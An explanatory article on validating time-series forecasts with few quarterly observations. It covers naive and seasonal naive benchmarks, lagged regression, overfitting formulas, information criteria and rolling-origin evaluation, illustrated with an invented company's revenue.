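# Validating Time-Series Forecasts on Small Samples: Data Splits, Lagged Predictors, Overfitting and Consensus Benchmarks

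## Forecasting from a few years of quarterly data

Time-series forecasting estimates future values of a quantity from its past values, often with the help of other data. *Know your time series*, a chapter of an online textbook on demand forecasting, defines the two components of a time series as a measurement and a time index that orders the measurements. Quarterly revenue, gross domestic product and the unemployment rate are examples. The forecast horizon is the distance between the latest known period and the period being forecast. A forecast of next quarter's revenue has a horizon of one quarter.

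Quarterly records are often short because a year adds only four figures. *Revenue Forecasting for Enterprise Products* (2017), a paper on methods for Microsoft's finance department, lists this difficulty first. Wu, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *CAME*, forecast the revenue of 12 large technology companies from 336 company-quarters, or 28 per company. Fleder and Shah (2020), in *Forecasting with Alternative Data*, had 306 quarters for 34 companies, or nine each. A forecaster with so little data has to estimate a model, choose among alternatives and judge the accuracy of the result from the same few numbers.

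### A company with 24 quarters of revenue

The figures below belong to an invented company and give its revenue in millions of dollars over six years. Later calculations return to them.

| Year | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 104 | 98 | 126 |
| 2 | 106 | 111 | 107 | 135 |
| 3 | 112 | 115 | 113 | 146 |
| 4 | 121 | 127 | 120 | 150 |
| 5 | 124 | 133 | 129 | 163 |
| 6 | 137 | 139 | 136 | 170 |

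Revenue grows over time and jumps every fourth quarter, as a retailer's might. The simplest forecast for such a series is the naive forecast, which repeats the last observed value. It is the best possible forecast for a random walk, a series whose changes are unpredictable. It does badly here because it predicts holiday-level revenue for the slack quarter that follows. The seasonal naive forecast instead repeats the value from the same quarter a year earlier, so the forecast for the first quarter of year 5 is 121, the figure from the first quarter of year 4.

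Forecast error is the outcome minus the forecast. For the last eight quarters, with each naive forecast made one quarter ahead, the errors are:

| Quarter | Revenue | Naive error | Seasonal naive error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 5 Q1 | 124 | −26 | 3 |
| Year 5 Q2 | 133 | 9 | 6 |
| Year 5 Q3 | 129 | −4 | 9 |
| Year 5 Q4 | 163 | 34 | 13 |
| Year 6 Q1 | 137 | −26 | 13 |
| Year 6 Q2 | 139 | 2 | 6 |
| Year 6 Q3 | 136 | −3 | 7 |
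| Year 6 Q4 | 170 | 34 | 7 |

Three measures summarize a column of errors in one number. The mean absolute error (MAE) is the average size of the errors, ignoring their signs. It is 17.25 for the naive forecast and 8.0 for the seasonal naive. The mean squared error (MSE) is the average of the squared errors, 471.75 and 74.75 respectively. Squared dollars are hard to interpret, so forecasters usually take the square root. The resulting root mean squared error (RMSE) is 21.7 for the naive forecast and 8.6 for the seasonal naive, in millions of dollars like the MAE.

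RMSE squares the errors, which gives large misses more weight. Fleder and Shah report their model's errors for one company over nine quarters, as percentages of revenue. The worst miss, 22.4%, makes up 27% of the sum of the absolute errors and 45% of the sum of the squared errors. An RMSE over eight or nine quarters can therefore mostly reflect one bad quarter. That may be a fault for some uses, but a company that can absorb small misses and not a large one has reason to prefer RMSE.

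### The first hurdle

Any more elaborate method should at least beat the naive forecasts, which take almost no work to make and have no coefficients to estimate, but many methods do not. *Low-hanging fruit*, a chapter on simple methods from the same demand-forecasting textbook, cites a 2014 study by Morlidge of several businesses, in which half of the forecasts did not improve on the naive one. The naive forecast is relatively harder to beat when records are short, because a complicated method has little data from which to estimate its coefficients. *Forecasting Commencing Enrolments Under Data Sparsity* (2026), a study of student numbers at universities, found the naive forecast competitive in short samples and used it as the lower bound for acceptable performance.

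The seasonal naive forecast is a fairer comparison for seasonal data than the plain naive forecast. *IND-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for pretrained forecasting models (models trained once on many other series) on industrial data, scores every forecast relative to the seasonal naive forecast, which is set to 1. The plain naive forecast scores 1.217 for absolute error across the benchmark's nine data sources, about 22% worse. That average understates the gap on seasonal data, because the two forecasts are identical wherever a task has no seasonal period. Beating the plain naive forecast on quarterly retail revenue mostly shows that a model has captured the yearly rise in December sales.

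The seasonal naive forecast has no term for growth, so it is consistently too low for a growing company. All eight of its errors in the table are positive. Adding a typical year's growth may be enough to beat it.

The consensus forecast is a harder benchmark to beat. It is the mean or median of several analysts' or economists' published forecasts for the same figure. Fleder and Shah, for instance, compared their model with the consensus of Wall Street analysts.

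### Regression, lags and usable rows

A regression predicts one quantity from others by means of a weighted sum. For the invented company it might take this form:

revenue = b0 + b1 × (revenue one quarter earlier) + b4 × (revenue four quarters earlier)

The quantities on the right are the predictors, and the weights b0, b1 and b4 are the coefficients. Ordinary regression chooses the coefficients that minimize the sum of squared errors over the available quarters. A lag is an earlier value of a series used as a predictor. Lag 1 is the value from the previous quarter, and lag 4 is the value from the same quarter a year earlier. The seasonal naive forecast is the special case in which b4 is 1 and the other coefficients are 0.

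To estimate the coefficients, the forecaster arranges the data in rows, each holding one quarter's revenue and the predictors for that quarter. A model with lags up to four needs the four preceding quarters to fill in a row, so the first usable row is quarter 5, and 24 quarters of revenue yield 20 rows. The first four quarters serve only as predictors.

In the *Forecasting very short time series* section of their forecasting textbook, Hyndman and Athanasopoulos reject the common rule that a model needs at least 30 observations. They write that the only theoretical limit is that there must be more observations than coefficients, though in practice one usually needs substantially more. How many more depends on how noisy the series is, so twenty observations may be plenty for a steady utility but far too few for a chipmaker.

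### Fitting the past and forecasting the future

A regression's residuals, its errors on the quarters used to estimate its coefficients, are a poor guide to its accuracy because estimation has already made them as small as it could. Some of the fit is due to chance and does not recur in new quarters, a problem called overfitting. Hyndman and Athanasopoulos therefore insist, in *Evaluating forecast accuracy*, on judging a model only by genuine forecasts, which are forecasts of data that played no part in fitting it. The standard approach is to split the rows into a training set, which the forecaster uses to estimate the coefficients, and a test set, which the forecaster uses only to measure forecast error.

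Suppose the forecaster keeps the last eight rows (years 5 and 6) as the test set, leaving 12 rows (years 2 to 4) for training. About the smallest model that still has something to estimate is last year's figure for the same quarter plus a fixed amount of growth. In the training rows, year-on-year revenue growth was 6, 7, 9, 9, 6, 4, 6, 11, 9, 12, 7 and 4 million. The average is 7.5 million, so the forecast for each test quarter is the figure for the same quarter a year earlier plus 7.5 million.

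| Forecast | MAE, test set | RMSE, test set |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | 17.25 | 21.7 |
| Seasonal naive | 8.0 | 8.6 |
| Seasonal naive plus 7.5 | 2.6 | 3.3 |

Estimating a single coefficient cuts the error by more than half. But even with only one coefficient, the model's RMSE on the training rows, 2.4, is lower than its error over the next two years, so a forecaster who quoted the training figure would have overstated the model's accuracy.

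The error on new quarters comes partly from misestimating average growth and partly from each quarter's ordinary variation around that average, which no estimate of the average can remove. Growth in the test years averaged 8.0 million, and the estimate was 7.5 million. The test MSE was 11.0 and would still have been 10.75 with the correct average, so most of the error came from ordinary variation. Each further coefficient adds its own estimation error, and with only 12 training rows the added error is soon no longer small.

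### One stock of rows for every purpose

Twelve training rows can support only a few coefficients. A regression with a constant and four lags has five coefficients, or 2.4 rows per coefficient. Adding three seasonal terms brings the total to eight, leaving only four more rows than coefficients.

Shrinking the test set to four quarters increases the training set to 16 rows, but the test then contains each season only once, so one unusual Christmas can decide the result. With 12 test quarters the result is more stable, but it applies to a model trained on only eight rows, which nobody would use in practice. Wu and colleagues hold out the last eight of each company's 28 quarters, a compromise similar to the one in the invented example. Hyndman and Athanasopoulos, however, think a short series does not have enough data to withhold any for testing.

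Even in a test of eight or nine quarters, a single quarter can change which forecast looks more accurate. For the company whose errors Fleder and Shah print, their model's mean absolute error over nine quarters was 9.1%, against 9.9% for the analysts' consensus. In the sixth quarter, the model missed by 3.0% and the consensus by 18.2%. Without that quarter, the consensus has the lower mean error, at 8.8% against the model's 9.8%.

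The forecaster also needs the 20 rows to make decisions about the model, and gains only one new row every three months. These decisions include how many lags to use, whether an outside predictor improves the forecast enough to keep, whether the oldest quarters still describe the business, and which of several candidate models to choose. If the forecaster makes them using the training rows, the same amount of data has to support more decisions. If the forecaster uses the test rows, the test set has helped to shape the model and no longer gives an independent measure of its error.

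That rate could fall. In May 2026 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) proposed letting US public companies file half-yearly reports instead of the quarterly ones it now requires, according to Newsfile's *SEC Proposes Amendments to Permit Optional Semiannual Reporting by Public Companies* (2026). The change was still a proposal in late November, when Knowledge at Wharton's *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (2026) criticised it for overstating its benefits and understating its harms. If the SEC adopts the rule, a company that takes up the option and publishes no quarterly revenue by other means will produce 12 outcomes in six years instead of 24.

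### Why weekly data do not lengthen the record

Many predictors are available more often than revenue. Payment-card spending, web traffic and shop visits can be measured weekly or daily, and 24 quarters contain about 312 weeks. But a forecaster estimating how card spending translates into reported revenue still has only 24 observations, because the company has reported revenue only 24 times. The weekly data adds predictors to each observation. Entering a quarter's 13 weekly totals as separate predictors would require 13 coefficients, more than the 12 training rows can determine.

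Fleder and Shah's work shows that frequent card data can help to trace a company's revenue within a quarter but cannot establish its scale. They had card transaction totals for each company, typically weekly or fortnightly, from a data set that captured an unknown fraction of consumer spending. Their model treats daily revenue as a hidden quantity that drifts from day to day, treats the card totals as noisy signals of it, and requires the daily amounts to add up to the reported quarterly revenue. The forecast can change with each new card total. Fleder asks in MIT News' *Model beats Wall Street analysts in forecasting business financials* how anyone would know that the cards show 1% of a company's sales, if they do. That fraction has to be estimated from the quarterly reports, and two years contain only eight of them, compared with roughly 100 weekly card figures. Fleder and Shah also prove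 that their model's estimation error falls as companies disclose true totals more often.

Weekly predictors can improve a forecast by adding fresh information about the current quarter, but there is still just as little evidence of how accurate the forecast is.

### Why neighbouring quarters count for less

Even the count of 24 overstates how much information the data contain. Statistical formulas often assume that observations are independent, but neighbouring quarters share customers, prices, products and economic conditions, and an unusually good quarter tends to follow another good one.

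A standard formula approximates the loss. If deviations from the average have a correlation of r between adjacent quarters, r² two quarters apart, r³ three quarters apart and so on, then n quarters determine the average about as precisely as n × (1 − r) / (1 + r) independent observations. With r at 0.5, the 24 quarters are equivalent to about eight independent observations.

Year-on-year changes, which are also the errors of the seasonal naive forecast, overlap by construction. If the invented company wins a large customer in the first quarter of year 5 and keeps it, revenue is higher than a year earlier in that quarter and the next three, so a single event produces four good quarters in the table of errors. When the underlying quarterly changes are independent and equally variable, two neighbouring year-on-year changes share three of their four components and have a correlation of 0.75.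 The 20 year-on-year changes in the record then determine average growth about as well as five independent ones, and six years of data also contain five steps from one year to the next.

These figures apply to averages. A regression with suitable lags can account for part of the dependence, and then only the correlation that remains in its errors matters. But lags can't add events to the record. Six years may contain one recession or none, so a model trained on them has little or no evidence to use when the next one arrives.

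Pooling companies helps less than the row count implies, for a similar reason. The test set of Wu and colleagues has 96 rows, but they cover the same eight fiscal quarters for 12 large technology companies. A boom in data-centre spending would raise revenue at several of these companies at once, and a model that happened to suit the boom would score well on each of them.

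## Why a close fit to past quarters overstates accuracy

The growth model for the invented company had an RMSE of 2.4 on its training rows and 3.3 on the test quarters. Part of that gap was chance, but some gap arises whenever a forecaster estimates coefficients. For ordinary least-squares regression, a short calculation gives the expected size of the gap.

Suppose each outcome is a weighted sum of p predictors, plus an intercept (the constant b0) and an error. The errors average zero, have variance σ², and are independent of one another and of the predictors. A forecaster who knew the true coefficients would have an expected MSE of σ² on any row, past or future. If the forecaster instead estimates the coefficients from n rows, the expected MSE is below σ² on those rows and above σ² on any other.

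### The error on the training rows

Least squares moves its fitted values towards the outcomes, including the part of each outcome that is pure error. If one row's outcome had been 1 million higher, the fitted value for that row would have been h million higher, where h is the row's leverage, a number between 0 and 1. The expected squared residual in that row is σ² × (1 − h). As Tipton (2026) notes in *Designing for Prediction*, the leverages always add up to the number of coefficients, p + 1, whatever values the predictors take. Summing over the rows and dividing by n gives:

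expected training MSE = σ² × (n − p − 1) / n

Each fitted coefficient lowers the expected sum of squared residuals by the error variance, σ², whether or not its predictor is related to the outcome. With 20 rows and an intercept, the expected training MSE is 0.85σ² for two predictors and 0.55σ² for eight.

### The error on a new row

The expected squared error of a forecast for a new row is σ², the variance of that row's own error, plus an amount due to misestimated coefficients. That amount can be calculated exactly if the rows are independent draws from one population and the predictors are jointly normal (every weighted sum of them follows a bell curve).

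*Teacher Supervision, Fixed Representations and Calibration* (2026), a paper on models that score candidates, proves that in a regression with normal predictors and no intercept, misestimating the coefficients adds σ² × p / (n − p − 1) to the expected squared error. Given the predictors, the variance of the estimated coefficients is σ² times the inverse of the matrix of the predictors' sums of squares and cross-products. That inverse averages 1 / (n − p − 1) times the inverse of the predictors' true covariance matrix. The predictors in a new row have the same covariance matrix, so the matrix and its inverse cancel. Correlation among the predictors therefore does not affect the added error, as long as it persists in the new rows.

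With an intercept, the forecaster also has to estimate the averages. That uses up one row, so n − p − 1 becomes n − p − 2, and uncertainty about the averages multiplies the whole by 1 + 1/n:

expected MSE on a new row = σ² × (1 + 1/n) × (n − 2) / (n − p − 2)

For 20 rows the two formulas give:

| Predictors | Training MSE | New-row MSE | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95σ² | 1.05σ² | 1.1 |
| 1 | 0.90σ² | 1.11σ² | 1.2 |
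| 2 | 0.85σ² | 1.18σ² | 1.4 |
| 4 | 0.75σ² | 1.35σ² | 1.8 |
| 8 | 0.55σ² | 1.89σ² | 3.4 |
| 12 | 0.35σ² | 3.15σ² | 9.0 |
| 16 | 0.15σ² | 9.45σ² | 63 |

With each added predictor, the training error falls by the same amount, while the error on new rows rises by more each time. Some of this rise would occur even if the new rows had the same predictor values as the training rows, a case Lord (1950) worked out in *Efficiency of Prediction When a Regression Equation from One Sample Is Used*. The expected error in that case is σ² × (1 + (p + 1)/n), or 1.45σ² for eight predictors. The remaining 0.44σ² arises because the new rows' predictor values differ from those in the training rows.

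*Determining Minimum Sample Sizes for Multiple Regression Grade Prediction Equations for Colleges* (Sawyer, 1984) expresses the new-row formula as an inflation of the RMSE and reports a test on real data. Equations using eight test scores and school grades were estimated on one class and then used to predict the first-year grades of students who arrived two years later. The mean absolute error was 0.53 grade points when the equations were estimated on every student. It was 23% higher, at 0.65, with random subsamples of 25 students per college, and 8% higher, at 0.57, with 50. The formula gives increases of 26% and 11%. The observed increases may be slightly smaller because the testing organisation averages two four-predictor equations, which should overfit a little less than one equation with eight.

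The formula assumes independent rows and normally distributed predictors. Quarters, unlike students, are not close to independent, and seasonal terms that take only the values 0 and 1 are not normal. For quarterly data, the formula therefore gives only an approximate correction. Rosset and Tibshirani (2017), in *From Fixed-X to Random-X Regression*, prove that new predictor values never reduce the expected error of least squares, whatever their distribution. In their simulations with 100 rows and 50 predictors, the exact figure for normal predictors was also very accurate for evenly spread ones, but quite a bit too low for predictors with occasional extreme values. Quarterly data that include a pandemic lockdown contain such extreme values.

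As a rough guide, a regression with four lags fitted to the invented company's 12 training rows has an expected training MSE of 0.58σ² and an expected new-row MSE of 1.81σ². Adding three seasonal terms would make the model look considerably more accurate, because the expected training MSE falls to 0.33σ², but its forecasts would be much worse, with an expected new-row MSE of 3.61σ².

The formula applies only when p is below n − 2, the point at which the expected error becomes infinite. With more predictors than rows, many sets of coefficients fit the training data perfectly. Patil, Du and Tibshirani (2024), in *Revisiting Optimism and Model Complexity in the Wake of Overparameterized Machine Learning*, show that the error can then fall again as the number of predictors grows, a pattern called double descent. In their example with 100 rows, the best model had more predictors than rows, though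 the extra predictors also brought the model closer to the truth. Some macroeconomic forecasters also use more predictors than rows. *Double Descent and Benign Overfitting in Macroeconomic Forecasting* (2026), for example, uses about 240 quarterly series and estimation windows of 40 quarters. Forecasting methods for this setting have to restrain the coefficients in some way, which ordinary least squares does not do.

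### How much noise appears to explain

Forecasters often report fit as R², the share of the outcome's variation that a regression accounts for in the training rows. It equals 1 minus the ratio of the sum of squared residuals to the sum of squared deviations from the average outcome.

When a regression is fitted to 20 rows with eight predictors that have nothing to do with the outcome, the expected sum of squared deviations from the average is 19σ², and the expected sum of squared residuals is 11σ². With normal errors, the expected R² is 8/19, or about 0.42, and one such regression in 20 will have an R² of 0.68 or more. On new rows, the regression has an expected MSE of 1.89σ², compared with 1.05σ² for forecasting the average of the 20 outcomes, so using the eight predictors raises the expected MSE by 80%.

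R² stays inflated in much larger samples if the true relationship is weak. *The number of subjects per variable required in linear regression analyses* (Austin and Steyerberg, 2015) simulated outcomes from hospital records with 13 predictor terms. With 20 patients per term, the average R² was 15% too high when its true value was 0.24, and 43% too high when it was 0.10.

### When to leave out a true predictor

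Forecasts may be more accurate without a predictor, even one that really does affect the outcome. Leaving it out introduces bias because the forecasts ignore a real effect, but keeping it adds variance because its estimated coefficient would differ in another sample. Leaving it out improves the forecasts if the variance would add more to the squared error than the bias does.

Suppose σ is 4 million dollars, so σ² is 16, and the model already has two useful predictors and 20 rows. A one-standard-deviation change in a third predictor, independent of the other two, moves revenue by 0.8 million dollars. Omitting this predictor adds 0.8², or 0.64, to the error variance. Including it gives its coefficient an expected sampling variance of σ² / (n − 5), which is 16/15, or 1.07. That is more than 0.64, so the smaller model has the lower expected MSE on a new row, 19.7 against 20.2.

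With 40 rows, the sampling variance falls to 16/35, or 0.46, and including the predictor lowers the expected MSE from 18.0 to 17.8. Under these assumptions, omitting a predictor improves the forecast on average when its squared effect is smaller than the variance of its estimate. But the forecaster does not know the true effect, and with 20 rows the estimate has a standard error of about 1 million, which is larger than the effect itself. Twenty rows are therefore too few to show whether omitting the predictor would help.

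Leaving out one weak predictor reduces the expected error only slightly, but leaving out several reduces it more. If six predictors each contribute 0.04σ², as this one does, a model without any of them has an expected MSE of 1.46σ² on a new row, and a model with all six has 1.89σ². Narula (1974), in *Predictive Mean Square Error and Stochastic Regressor Variables*, proposed a decision rule for dropping predictors on these grounds. Breiman (1992) went further in *The Little Bootstrap and Other Methods for Dimensionality Selection in Regression* and considered it rarely wise to use all the predictors when there are many.

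By the same comparison, a set of normally distributed predictors beats the plain average only if the share of the outcome's variance that they truly explain exceeds p / (n − 2). With 20 rows, this threshold is 11% for two predictors and 44% for eight.

Extreme predictor values raise the threshold of variance that predictors must explain for least squares to do better than predicting the average for everyone. Tipton analysed data on 620 people, using 100 measures of their smartphone use to predict how sociable they were. The formula for normally distributed predictors gives a threshold of 16%, but the phone measures were heavily skewed, so a few people had very high leverage and the threshold was 36%. The measures probably explained between 7% and 20% of the variance, so least squares predicted worse than the average did, even though the measures carried real information. Taking logarithms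 of the measures would have lowered the threshold to 18%.

### Adjusted R², AIC and AICc

Several statistics attempt to correct the training fit for the number of coefficients. The most familiar is adjusted R²:

adjusted R² = 1 − (1 − R²) × (n − 1) / (n − p − 1)

Adjusted R² removes the average contribution of noise. For eight noise predictors with an R² of 8/19, adjusted R² is exactly 0, and Austin and Steyerberg found almost no bias in adjusted R² at any sample size they tried. But it estimates the share of variance that the predictors would explain if their true coefficients were known, so it leaves out the added error from forecasting with estimated coefficients. In the smartphone data, adjusted R² was 0.13, while the equivalent measure for people left out of the estimation was −0.17.

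The Akaike information criterion (AIC) is stricter. For a regression with normal errors it is, apart from a constant:

AIC = n × ln(training MSE) + 2k

Lower values are better. Here k counts every free parameter, including the intercept and the error variance, so k = p + 2. The penalty of 2k relies on a large-sample approximation that is poor for 20 rows. Hurvich and Tsai proposed a small-sample correction in 1989, which Soch (2022) sets out in *Corrected Akaike information criterion*:

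AICc = AIC + (2k² + 2k) / (n − k − 1)

With 20 rows, the correction is modest for a small model and dominates for a large one:

| Predictors | k | AIC penalty | Correction | AICc penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 8 | 2.7 | 10.7 |
| 4 | 6 | 12 | 6.5 | 18.5 |
| 8 | 10 | 20 | 24.4 | 44.4 |
| 12 | 14 | 28 | 84.0 | 112.0 |

A more direct method is to multiply the training MSE by the ratio of the new-row formula to the training formula, which is 1.39 for two predictors and 3.44 for eight. Ranking models this way is equivalent to ranking them by the Sp criterion, which Rosset and Tibshirani trace to Tukey in 1967.

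To compare the four, suppose a forecaster with 20 rows is choosing between a model with two predictors and one with eight, where the extra six are pure noise. The table shows how far the training MSE has to fall for the larger model to score better, and how often that happens by chance with normally distributed errors.

| Criterion | Fall needed in training MSE | Noise wins |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusted R² | 35% | 47% of the time |
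| AIC | 45% | 26% |
| Sp | 60% | 7% |
| AICc | 82% | 0.2% |

Adjusted R² is little better than a coin toss here. AICc almost never admits the noise predictors, but it would also reject useful ones. The six extra predictors would reduce the expected squared error on new rows if their combined true contribution exceeded 0.6σ², but AICc would typically reject them until it reached about 2.5σ². AICc is this strict because it scores the whole predicted distribution, including the estimated error variance, which is much too small in an overfitted model. A forecaster who cares only about the squared error of a point forecast has reason to prefer Sp for large models, though Sp is also noisy. Rosset and Tibshirani calculate that when there are half as many predictors as rows, having to estimate σ² makes the variance of such a criterion about 16 times as large.

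AICc has other limits. It is undefined when k = n − 1, which with 20 rows means 17 predictors. *Information criteria and normal regression* (2013) identifies two difficult cases: models of which neither is a special case of the other, and models that cannot match the true process whatever their coefficients. Both are common in revenue forecasting, where a forecaster may be choosing between a model based on card spending and one based on web traffic, neither of which is literally true. AICc scores are also comparable only between models estimated on the same rows. A model with one lag could use 23 of the company's 24 quarters and a model with four lags only 20, so the forecaster must drop three rows from the first before comparing them. The penalty also does not account for models that the forecaster tried and discarded.

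### Rules of thumb

Many forecasters skip these criteria and limit the number of predictors with a simple ratio of observations to predictors. Austin and Steyerberg trace several of these ratios to their sources. Harrell's textbook *Regression Modeling Strategies* (2001) set ten subjects per predictor as the minimum for accurate prediction with linear regression. Tabachnick and Fidell preferred 20 but would accept five. Schmidt's 1971 simulations led to a minimum of 15 to 20, but he was asking when a regression does better than adding up the predictors.

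A similar rule of ten, from simulations that Peduzzi and colleagues published in 1995 and 1996, does not apply to quarterly revenue. It requires ten events, not ten observations, per predictor in logistic and Cox regression, which medical researchers use to predict whether or when an event such as a death occurs. Vittinghoff and McCulloch (2007), in *Relaxing the rule of ten events per variable*, found the rule too strict in a range of circumstances even for these models.

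The limit of √n predictors for n data points has no obvious original source. Breiman and Freedman (1983), in *How Many Variables Should Be Entered in a Regression Equation?*, showed that prediction error is lowest when the number of predictors is a small fraction of the number of data points, but their result does not specifically support the square root.

The percentages come from the new-row formula and show how far the expected RMSE under each rule exceeds σ, the RMSE of a forecaster who knows the true coefficients.

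| Rule | Predictors with 20 rows | Excess RMSE | Predictors with 40 rows | Excess RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two rows per predictor | 10 | 54% | 20 | 47% |
| Five rows per predictor | 4 | 16% | 8 | 14% |
| At most √n predictors | 4 | 16% | 6 | 10% |
| Ten rows per predictor | 2 | 9% | 4 | 7% |
| Fifteen rows per predictor | 1 | 5% | 2 | 4% |

Requiring ten rows per predictor works fairly well. The square-root rule is stricter than that above 100 rows but looser below, where quarterly forecasters most need a limit. Austin and Steyerberg recommend two rows per predictor, which would work very badly for forecasting, but they did not intend it for that purpose. They found that with two subjects per predictor, the coefficients were about right on average over many samples and their standard errors were accurate. A forecaster has only one sample, and its coefficients can be far from that average.

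Sawyer's approximation is more useful than any fixed ratio of rows to predictors because it starts from the loss of accuracy the forecaster will accept. With p predictors, keeping the excess RMSE to 10% requires about 5.8p + 6.8 rows, and keeping it to 5% requires about 10.8p + 11.8. Twenty rows are therefore enough for two predictors at the 10% level but too few for even one at the 5% level.

All of these figures are for a model whose predictors the forecaster chose before looking at the data. Austin and Steyerberg expect the required number of rows of data to be higher when the forecaster also uses the data to choose the predictors. A forecaster who tries 15 indicators and keeps the best two ends up with a two-predictor regression, but it is more overfitted than the two-predictor entry in any of these tables would suggest.

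## Dividing the quarters in time order

Criteria such as AICc and Sp estimate a model's error on new quarters from its fit to old ones, under assumptions that quarterly data satisfy only roughly. A forecaster can also measure that error directly by fitting the model to only the earlier quarters, forecasting the later ones and comparing the forecasts with the outcomes. The training quarters must come before the quarter being forecast, because a real forecaster doesn't have next year's revenue. Cross-validation leaves out each part of the data in turn, so it can train a model on quarters that come after the ones it forecasts.

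### A single holdout

The growth model's test on years 5 and 6 was a single holdout, in which the forecaster sets aside one block of quarters at the end of the series and estimates the coefficients once, from the earlier rows. This design does not specify when the forecaster makes each forecast. If the forecaster makes all eight at the end of year 4, revenue for year 5 is still unknown, so each forecast for year 6 must add two years' growth, or 15 million, to the figure from year 4. The errors are −4.5, −1.5, 1.5, 5.5, 1, −3, 1 and 5, and the RMSE is 3.4. But there is only one error for each of the eight horizons.

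Alternatively, the forecaster can keep the growth estimate of 7.5 million but start each forecast from the latest revenue, so the forecasts for year 6 use the actual figures for year 5. This version gave the RMSE of 3.3 for the growth model. In guidelines for testing forecasts on held-out data, Tashman (2000) distinguishes this updating from recalibration, which also re-estimates the coefficients as new data arrive.

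### Rolling the origin forward

Rolling-origin evaluation repeats the whole exercise every quarter, as a working forecaster would. For forecasts one quarter ahead:

1. Set the forecast origin at the end of year 4.
2. Collect the rows whose outcomes are known at the origin.
3. Estimate the coefficients from those rows.
4. Forecast the next quarter and save the forecast.
5. Move the origin forward one quarter and record the error.
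6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until the record ends, then summarize the errors.

Step 3 covers everything the forecaster calculates from the data, including any averages used to rescale the predictors. It also covers the choice of lags, if the data guide that choice. *Time-Series Foundation Models That Understand Data Revisions* (2026) recommends choosing lags and predictors in an earlier development period and freezing them before the final rolling test. Twenty rows leave little room for a separate development period, so the forecaster has to either fix these choices in advance by reasoning or repeat the selection at every origin.

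At the end of year 4, the 12 known year-on-year changes total 90 million, an average of 7.5 million. The forecast for the next quarter is therefore 121 + 7.5 = 128.5 million. The outcome is 124 million, so the error is −4.5 million. Adding the new change of 3 million brings the total to 93 million over 13 changes, and the average falls to 7.15 million. The table shows the same procedure for the following quarters, along with a version that averages only the latest four changes.

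| Quarter | Actual growth | Estimate, all past rows | Error | Estimate, last four rows | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 5 Q1 | 3 | 7.50 | −4.50 | 8.00 | −5.00 |
| Year 5 Q2 | 6 | 7.15 | −1.15 | 6.50 | −0.50 |
| Year 5 Q3 | 9 | 7.07 | 1.93 | 5.00 | 4.00 |
| Year 5 Q4 | 13 | 7.20 | 5.80 | 5.50 | 7.50 |
| Year 6 Q1 | 13 | 7.56 | 5.44 | 7.75 | 5.25 |
| Year 6 Q2 | 6 | 7.88 | −1.88 | 10.25 | −4.25 |
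| Year 6 Q3 | 7 | 7.78 | −0.78 | 10.25 | −3.25 |
| Year 6 Q4 | 7 | 7.74 | −0.74 | 9.75 | −2.75 |

Using all past rows gives an RMSE of 3.4, slightly worse than the 3.3 from leaving the growth estimate at 7.5 million, so the extra data happened not to help. The 3.4 combines the errors of eight models estimated on 12 to 19 rows, while the model that forecasts year 7 will have 20. Brooks, Burke and Stanescu (2015), in *Finite Sample Weighting of Recursive Forecast Errors*, propose weighting the errors of such a test instead of counting them equally.

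A single holdout and a rolling test can favour different models. *Rolling-Origin Validation Reverses Model Rankings in Multi-Step PM10 Forecasting* (2026) compared forecasts of particle pollution at one monitoring station. On a single split, the machine-learning method XGBoost beat the naive forecast at every horizon. In a rolling test, it no longer did so consistently at short horizons, and SARIMA, a seasonal statistical model, beat it at every horizon from one to seven days.

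Monahan and da Silva (2026), in *Quantifying Protocol-Induced Uncertainty in Comparative Predictive-Model Evaluation*, found that such reversals are common. With three candidate models, switching between the two designs changed the winner at 35.3% of 425 European stations and 31.5% of 365 American ones. With nine candidates, the European figure rose to 60.2%. Smaller adjustments within one design, such as moving the re-estimation dates, changed the winner at fewer than 5% of the European stations. Each station had at least five years of daily readings, so a ranking based on eight quarterly errors is unlikely to be more stable.

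### Expanding and sliding windows

A model can be trained on all past rows (an expanding window) or on a fixed number of the most recent rows (a sliding window). *Analyzing the retraining frequency of global forecasting models* (2025) lists the window type among the main design choices in a rolling test, along with the size of the test set, the horizon and the step by which the origin moves. According to *The cost of ensembling* (2025), most practitioners prefer an expanding window when series are short.

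In the example, the four-row window has an RMSE of 4.5, against 3.4 for the expanding one. Its growth estimate swings between 5 and 10.25 million because one unusual quarter makes up 25% of the average. An eight-row window does about as well as the expanding one, with an RMSE of 3.3. Windows in published work are often far longer. *Out-of-Sample Forecast Tests Robust to the Choice of Window Size* (Rossi and Inoue, 2012) lists quarterly exchange-rate studies with windows of 42 to 104 quarters, all longer than the invented company's entire history.

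A sliding window helps when the business has changed so much that the old rows no longer represent it. Suppose that a year ago average growth rose from 7.5 million to 15 million, so 12 rows come from before the change and four from after it. An expanding window estimates growth at about 9.4 million, which is 5.6 million too low. A four-row window gives an unbiased estimate, 15 million on average, but it is still noisy.

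How large does the change have to be before dropping the old rows pays? If n rows predate the change and k rows follow it, and growth varies independently around its average with standard deviation s, the expanding window misses the new average by n / (n + k) of the change. Its estimate has variance s² / (n + k), compared with s² / k for a window containing only the new rows. Adding the squared bias to the variance, the short window has the lower expected squared error when

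change in average growth > s × √(1/n + 1/k)

For the invented company, s is about 2.5 million, so with 12 old rows and four new ones the threshold is about 1.5 million. Because year-on-year changes overlap, four of them provide less information than the formula assumes, which raises the threshold. The formula's threshold is also the standard error of the estimated change, so a change just large enough to justify a short window is too small to detect reliably. A forecaster usually needs outside knowledge, such as news of a merger or a new accounting rule, to decide whether to use a short window.

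### Forecasting more than one quarter ahead

With the first origin at the end of year 4, eight held-out quarters provide eight forecasts one quarter ahead but only five forecasts four quarters ahead, because the first four-quarter-ahead forecast is for the last quarter of year 5. In general, m held-out quarters provide m − h + 1 forecasts at a horizon of h quarters.

Longer horizons also reduce the number of training rows. Suppose a regression predicts revenue four quarters ahead from the latest four quarters of revenue. At the end of year 4, the newest usable row pairs the four quarters of year 3 with revenue in the last quarter of year 4. The predictors for later rows are already known, but their outcomes lie in year 5. The regression therefore has nine training rows, instead of the 12 available with a one-quarter horizon. A forecaster who assigns rows to the training set by the date of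 their predictors would include outcomes from year 5 in the estimation.

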